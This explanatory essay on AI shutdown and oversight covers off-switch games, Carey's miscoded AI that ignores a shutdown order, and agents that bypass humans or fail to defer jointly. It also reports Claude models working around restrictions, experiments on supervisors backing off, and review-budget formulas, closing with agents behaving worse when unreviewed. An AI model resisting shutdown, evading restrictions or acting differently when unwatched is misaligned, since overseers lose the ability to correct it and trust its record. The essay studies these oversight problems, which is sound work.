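With σ and β both at 1, the AI defers if it expects the action to be worth between −0.5 and 0.5. It acts if the expected value is higher and switches itself off if it is lower. Doubling σ, the AI's uncertainty, makes the range four times as wide, while doubling β halves it. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) also concludes that when the human can err, an AI will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain.

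Making an AI as uncertain as possible about what the human wants would leave it unable to tell which action to propose. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the AI was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. Extra uncertainty made it more willing to defer but less useful, and the loss was larger when it had more actions to choose from.

Obeying a fallible human also has drawbacks. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites a result by Smitha Milli and colleagues that an AI with a good model of what such a human wants can serve the human better by sometimes disobeying. This result is of little use to a supervisor who cannot check how good the AI's model is.

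### If the AI's goal is wrong

The game assumes that the AI's goal is to give the human what the human wants, and that the AI is unsure only about what that is. This removes the conflict of interest from the principal-agent problem and leaves only the missing information. If the AI instead gained 10 from the action regardless of what the human thought of it, it would get 10 by acting at once and 6 by deferring to a perfect human.

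Programmers could create such a conflict by accident. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes an AI that chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth either 2 or −50, with equal odds. The human knows which. In one AI out of ten, a programming error has turned a minus sign into a plus, making the AI value the disaster at +54. That AI takes the risky action whatever the human orders. Overall, this produces a disaster 5% of the time and an average loss of 2.5, which is more than the human can gain in all the other cases together.

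An off switch that the AI can ignore does not help, because the faulty AI is sure that shutting down would be a mistake. It is uncertain about the human's wishes, as the theory requires, but every possibility it considers is wrong in the same direction. If the programmers instead hard-code the AI to obey the switch, the human can order the safe action and shut the AI down if it does anything else. The average payoff is then 0.9.

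Carey concludes that obedience to a shutdown command should depend on one small, verified piece of software instead of on all the AI's beliefs being right. This works only while the AI cannot avoid situations in which the shutdown command operates. Carey examines several ways of changing the AI's rewards so that it would not avoid those situations, and finds none satisfactory.

Other objections apply even if the programmers make no mistake. Neth's *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (2025) argues that an AI might not value learning, and that one that does might still not be certain of learning what people actually prefer. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' game, the AI can learn about its goal only from the human's decision. They acknowledge that if it could learn the same thing elsewhere, it might do better to disable the switch, find out, and then decide.

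An AI may also know something the human doesn't. In an example from *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), a human wants to delete some files. Only the human knows whether the computer runs an old or a new operating system, and only the AI knows which system the available code was written for. Suppose running code that fits the system is worth 3, running old code on the new system is worth −1, and running new code on the old system is worth −5 because it crashes the computer. All four combinations are equally likely.

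If the AI always asks, the human has to decide without knowing whether the code is old or new. Approval is worth −1 on average on the old system and 1 on the new one, so the human approves only on the new system, and the average payoff is 0.5. The two do better if the AI runs old code without asking, which is worth 1 on average, and asks only about new code. The human can then infer from a request that the code is new and approves it only on the new system, for an average payoff of 1.5. The overall average rises to 1.25, although the AI now bypasses the human half the time.

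The AI in this example is entirely loyal, and it bypasses the human because a bare request for approval conveys too little information. If it could tell the human which code it had, asking every time would be worth 1.5. A supervisor who wants an agent to ask more often may therefore need better reports more than a stronger veto.

*The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) gives a more general reason for doubt. Thornley wants an agent that shuts down when someone presses a shutdown button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Three theorems suggest that agents meeting some conditions that seem harmless will often try to influence whether the button is pressed, even when doing so leaves them worse off.

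Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that Claude models sometimes worked around restrictions during testing and internal use, with minimal real-world impact in the cases found so far.

### Two agents under one switch

In most of the previous section's experiments, each language model had its own earnings to protect. Agrawal and colleagues show that agents can fail to defer as a group even when they share a goal and each would defer alone.

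In the example, two AI agents each control an advertising campaign for the same firm, under one marketing manager. If both campaigns run, they share a budget, and the profit is 40% of what the first would earn alone plus 60% of what the second would earn alone. Both agents aim to maximize the firm's profit, but each expects its own campaign to earn 0.48 and the other's to lose 0.48, with a standard deviation of 1. The manager knows the true profits but sometimes makes mistakes (β = 1).

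If the second campaign is off, the first agent expects 0.49 from asking the manager and 0.48 from launching, so it asks. The second agent also asks if the first campaign is off. But if the second agent launches, the first expects −0.18 from asking and −0.10 from launching, because the manager, if asked, might run only the second campaign, which the first agent thinks is bad. Likewise, if the first agent launches, the second expects 0.03 from asking and 0.10 from launching. In the only equilibrium in which neither agent randomises, both launch without asking.

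Both agents estimate that they would be better off if both asked, since they would expect 0.39 and 0.40. That outcome is unstable because the first agent expects 0.41 if it launches while the second asks. Once the first launches, the second does too.

The example is close to the threshold, since a lone agent that expected 0.5 from its campaign would be indifferent about asking. However, Agrawal and colleagues report the same kind of failure for several other ways of combining the two values. They prove that, for any number of agents, the failure cannot occur if the value of all the actions together is exactly the sum of their separate values. Small departures from that sum are enough to cause the failure. For example, an agent that expects 0.4 from its campaign would defer if it were alone. But if running both campaigns added a bonus of 0.15, its campaign would contribute 0.55 whenever the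 other was running, and the agent would launch without asking.

A firm could reduce the problem by giving the two campaigns separate budgets and audiences, so that neither affects the other's profit. A more reliable manager would also help, because agents lose nothing by asking someone who always picks the best option. In the model, the agents choose at the same time without communicating. If they could talk, they might agree to ask, or at least compare their opinions of each other's campaigns.

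### When the supervisor causes the failures

Asking carries no penalty in these games. If each question took up human time worth 5 units, the AI in the first example would do better to act without asking, since even a perfect human adds only 4. *The Oversight Game* (2025) models this choice over many steps. At each step, the AI either acts or asks, and the human either trusts it or oversees it. In one simulation, the two learned independently. Near danger, the AI learned to ask and the human learned to oversee. Elsewhere, the AI acted and the human trusted it. They completed the task without a safety violation.

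Interventions can also damage the work they are meant to protect. Ziegler (2026), in *When the Governor Becomes the Disturbance*, built this damage into an experiment to see how a supervisor should respond. An AI agent had to find and summarise a file, but its instructions contained a mistake, such as a wrong folder name. At each step, the agent could list a folder, read a file or give its answer. A supervising program monitored the agent for failed and repeated actions. It could steer the agent towards looking around and block actions that had already failed.

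The supervisor's strictness was 0 at the start, 0.75 after a failed action, and up to 0.99 later on. Each time it rose, the experiment could make the agent's next tool call fail, with a probability of

cost setting × (increase in strictness)².

At a cost setting of 1, the first jump to 0.75 caused a failure 56% of the time. At the highest setting, 2, the formula gives more than 1, so the jump always caused a failure.

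The supervisor then prolonged the damage from a temporary fault by recording the failure against the action the agent had attempted and blocking the agent from trying it again. If that action was the right one, the agent could spend its remaining steps proposing it and being refused.

Ziegler's remedy makes the supervisor intervene less after it has caused failures. The supervisor keeps a running failure rate r. After each tool call, it multiplies r by 0.7, then adds 0.3 if the call failed because of the supervisor's own tightening. It then intervenes with probability 1 − kr, or not at all if this is negative, where k sets how sharply it backs off. With k at 3, a first failure raises r to 0.3 and cuts the chance of intervention from 100% to 10%. The chance rises to 37% after one clean tool call and 56% after two. When the supervisor holds back, the agent can retry the blocked action. But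 returning to full strictness is another increase in strictness, so it can cause another failure.

Ziegler tested the rule on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, with eight attempts at each of six tasks in every condition. The table shows the success rates.

| Cost setting | Constant supervision | Backing off, k = 1.5 | Backing off, k = 3 | Backing off, k = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 83% | 83% | 83% | 83% |
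| 1 | 58% | 75% | 77% | 77% |
| 2 | 33% | 50% | 75% | 71% |

At the highest setting, the constant supervisor blocked an average of 7.6 actions per attempt, while the supervisor with k = 3 blocked 0.3. The last two columns in the bottom row differ by only two successes out of 48, so the best value of k is unclear.

Most of the improvement came from three tasks, where successes rose from 1 in 24 attempts to 23. On another task, successes fell from 8 in 8 attempts to 5. One task scored zero under every kind of supervision, perhaps because the scoring program accepted only a particular wording. When the supervisor backed off with k at 3, the model gave an answer to that task every time, instead of once in 8 attempts.

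### Backing off at the right time

A supervisor that backs off also intervenes less overall, so the Gemini results can't show whether the timing matters. Ziegler tested timing separately on scripted agents, which choose actions at random according to fixed rules. The persistent agent tends to repeat failed actions, while the impulsive agent chooses more randomly. One comparison used a weak supervisor that intervened at a constant rate of 45%, close to the 46% that the backoff rule produced with the persistent agent. Each figure covers 16,000 runs.

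| Supervision | Success of the persistent agent | Success of the impulsive agent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 9% |
| Constant, without imposed failures | 88% | 51% |
| Constant, with imposed failures | 19% | 11% |
| Backing off, with imposed failures | 40% | 10% |
| Fixed weak, with imposed failures | 30% | 8% |

For the persistent agent, backing off after failures worked better than intervening equally often on a fixed schedule, so timing accounts for some of the gain. The fixed weak supervisor did no better than no supervisor. But the backoff rule recovered little of the benefit that supervision provided when it caused no failures. The impulsive agent needed guidance to succeed, and backing off did not help it.

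The agent produced more under less control because it got another chance to do what it was already trying to do. Less control also produces more under Aghion and Tirole's overloaded manager, but there it does so because the agent tries harder.

Ziegler imposed the failures and chose the formula for them, so the experiment shows what follows if tightening causes failures, but not how often tightening causes them in practice. The six tasks were closely related, and Ziegler picked them partly from a pilot run. The Gemini test also had no unsupervised condition. With k at 6, the supervisor was nearly absent and success was still 71%, so removing the supervisor altogether might have worked about as well.

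In the experiment, the rule was also given information that a real supervisor would lack, namely which failures it had caused. A supervisor guessing at this would sometimes attribute the agent's own mistakes to its interventions and relax when it should not. Ziegler suggests comparing the rule with simpler remedies, such as allowing a limited number of retries or letting the record of a failure expire. These would address the lasting block directly, without relaxing the rest of the supervision. This matters when a block is meant to prevent harm rather than wasted steps, because a supervisor that randomly stops intervening may do so just before a dangerous action.

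### Dividing a limited review budget

Ziegler's supervisor could afford to check every step. Human reviewers usually can't, and Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, proposes formulas for how much of an AI agent's work they need to review and where to concentrate. They start from the share of outputs that the agent gets right before review, s, and the share of errors that a reviewer catches and corrects, c. If reviewers check a fraction f of the outputs, the share that is right in the end is

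s + (1 − s) × c × f.

Suppose the agent is right 55% of the time, reviewers catch 65% of the errors in the outputs they check, and the target is 80% accuracy. Review has to add 25 percentage points, and checking everything would add 0.45 × 0.65, or about 29, so the reviewers need to check at least 85% of the outputs. If they can check only half, they will miss the target whichever half they choose, provided all outputs are equally likely to be wrong. If the agent were right 70% of the time, they would need to check only 51%. With the first agent, even full review could not reach a target of 90%, and in that case Azevedo advises against delegating the work until the agent, the reviewers or the task has changed.

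When the agent is better at some types of task than others, Azevedo's rule determines how much of each type to delegate under review. It minimises a total oversight burden, in which a type with success rate s and delegated share α contributes

α² / √(s(1 − s)),

while requiring the delegated work to produce enough correct results. The square makes it expensive to concentrate on one type. Setting the extra burden of each type in proportion to the extra correct results gives

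α proportional to s × √(s(1 − s)).

The right-hand side is 0.25 at a success rate of 50%, peaks at 0.32 at 75%, and falls to 0.27 at 90% and 0.10 at 99%. Azevedo reasons that reviewing very weak work mostly leads to redoing it, while reviewing very strong work rarely finds anything. A separate ceiling limits the agent's authority on tasks where it has not proved itself.

The peak at 75% depends heavily on how Azevedo measures the burden. The square root comes from a standard measure of statistical information and does not reflect the cost of reviewers' time. Without the square root, the same calculation would make α proportional to s, so the most reliable tasks would get the largest share. If reviewers catch the same share of errors everywhere, a supervisor who only wanted to catch as many errors as possible should review the weakest work first. A review of work that is right half the time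 would catch twice as many errors as a review of work that is right 75% of the time.

Azevedo also proposes a rule for ordering reviews and says it prioritizes the most uncertain items. But the published formula, 1/(s(1 − s)), is smallest when the success rate s is 50%, where uncertainty is greatest. The minimum amount of review is therefore a better guide than either rule for distributing it.

### What review hides

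The most useful advice in *Minimal Oversight* is to record the agent's results both before and after correction. If reviewers check everything and catch 70% of errors, a drop in the agent's own success rate from 80% to 60% lowers the share of correct final outputs only from 94% to 88%. A supervisor who sees only the final outputs will miss most of the decline and may give the agent more freedom than it deserves. In Azevedo's simulations, supervisors who relied on corrected results granted 36% too much authority.

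The same approach can be used to schedule the next check. Azevedo reconstructed a software project with 2,400 items, in which the best achievable quality was about 86% and the target was 75%. Subtracting about 4.6 points for workflow complexity left a margin of about 6.4 points. If quality falls by 1.2 points a period, the margin lasts about 5.3 periods. In simulations, this formula overestimated the time by about 20%, so a supervisor relying on it would tend to check too late.

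These simulations test the formulas only against a computer model built on the same assumptions, so they do not show whether those assumptions hold for working AI agents. Azevedo also did not compare the rules with strong alternatives from software testing or queue management.

The assumption of a fixed catch rate matters most when there is a lot to review. In the example with an 80% target, reviewers who had to check 85% of outputs might become tired or hurried. If their catch rate fell from 65% to 55% as a result, even reviewing every output would raise quality only to 79.75%, short of the target. AI reviewers may also share the agent's blind spots, and a good overall catch rate would then hide a poor one for the errors both models tend to make.

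Azevedo's formulas also count every error equally. Suppose an agent is right 75% of the time on a task where each error does 1 unit of harm, and 99% of the time on a task where each error does 100 units. The average harm per output is 0.25 units on the first task and 1 unit on the second, so reviewing the second is worth four times as much, even though reviewers will rarely find an error.

Finally, Azevedo's agents make mistakes at the same rate whether or not anyone reviews them. If an agent behaved worse when review was less likely, reducing review of its most reliable work could make that work less reliable, just as plants in good standing pollute under Harrington's light inspections. Its past success rate would then overstate how well it performs with less review. To detect this, the supervisor would have to keep checking a random sample of even the most trusted tasks.
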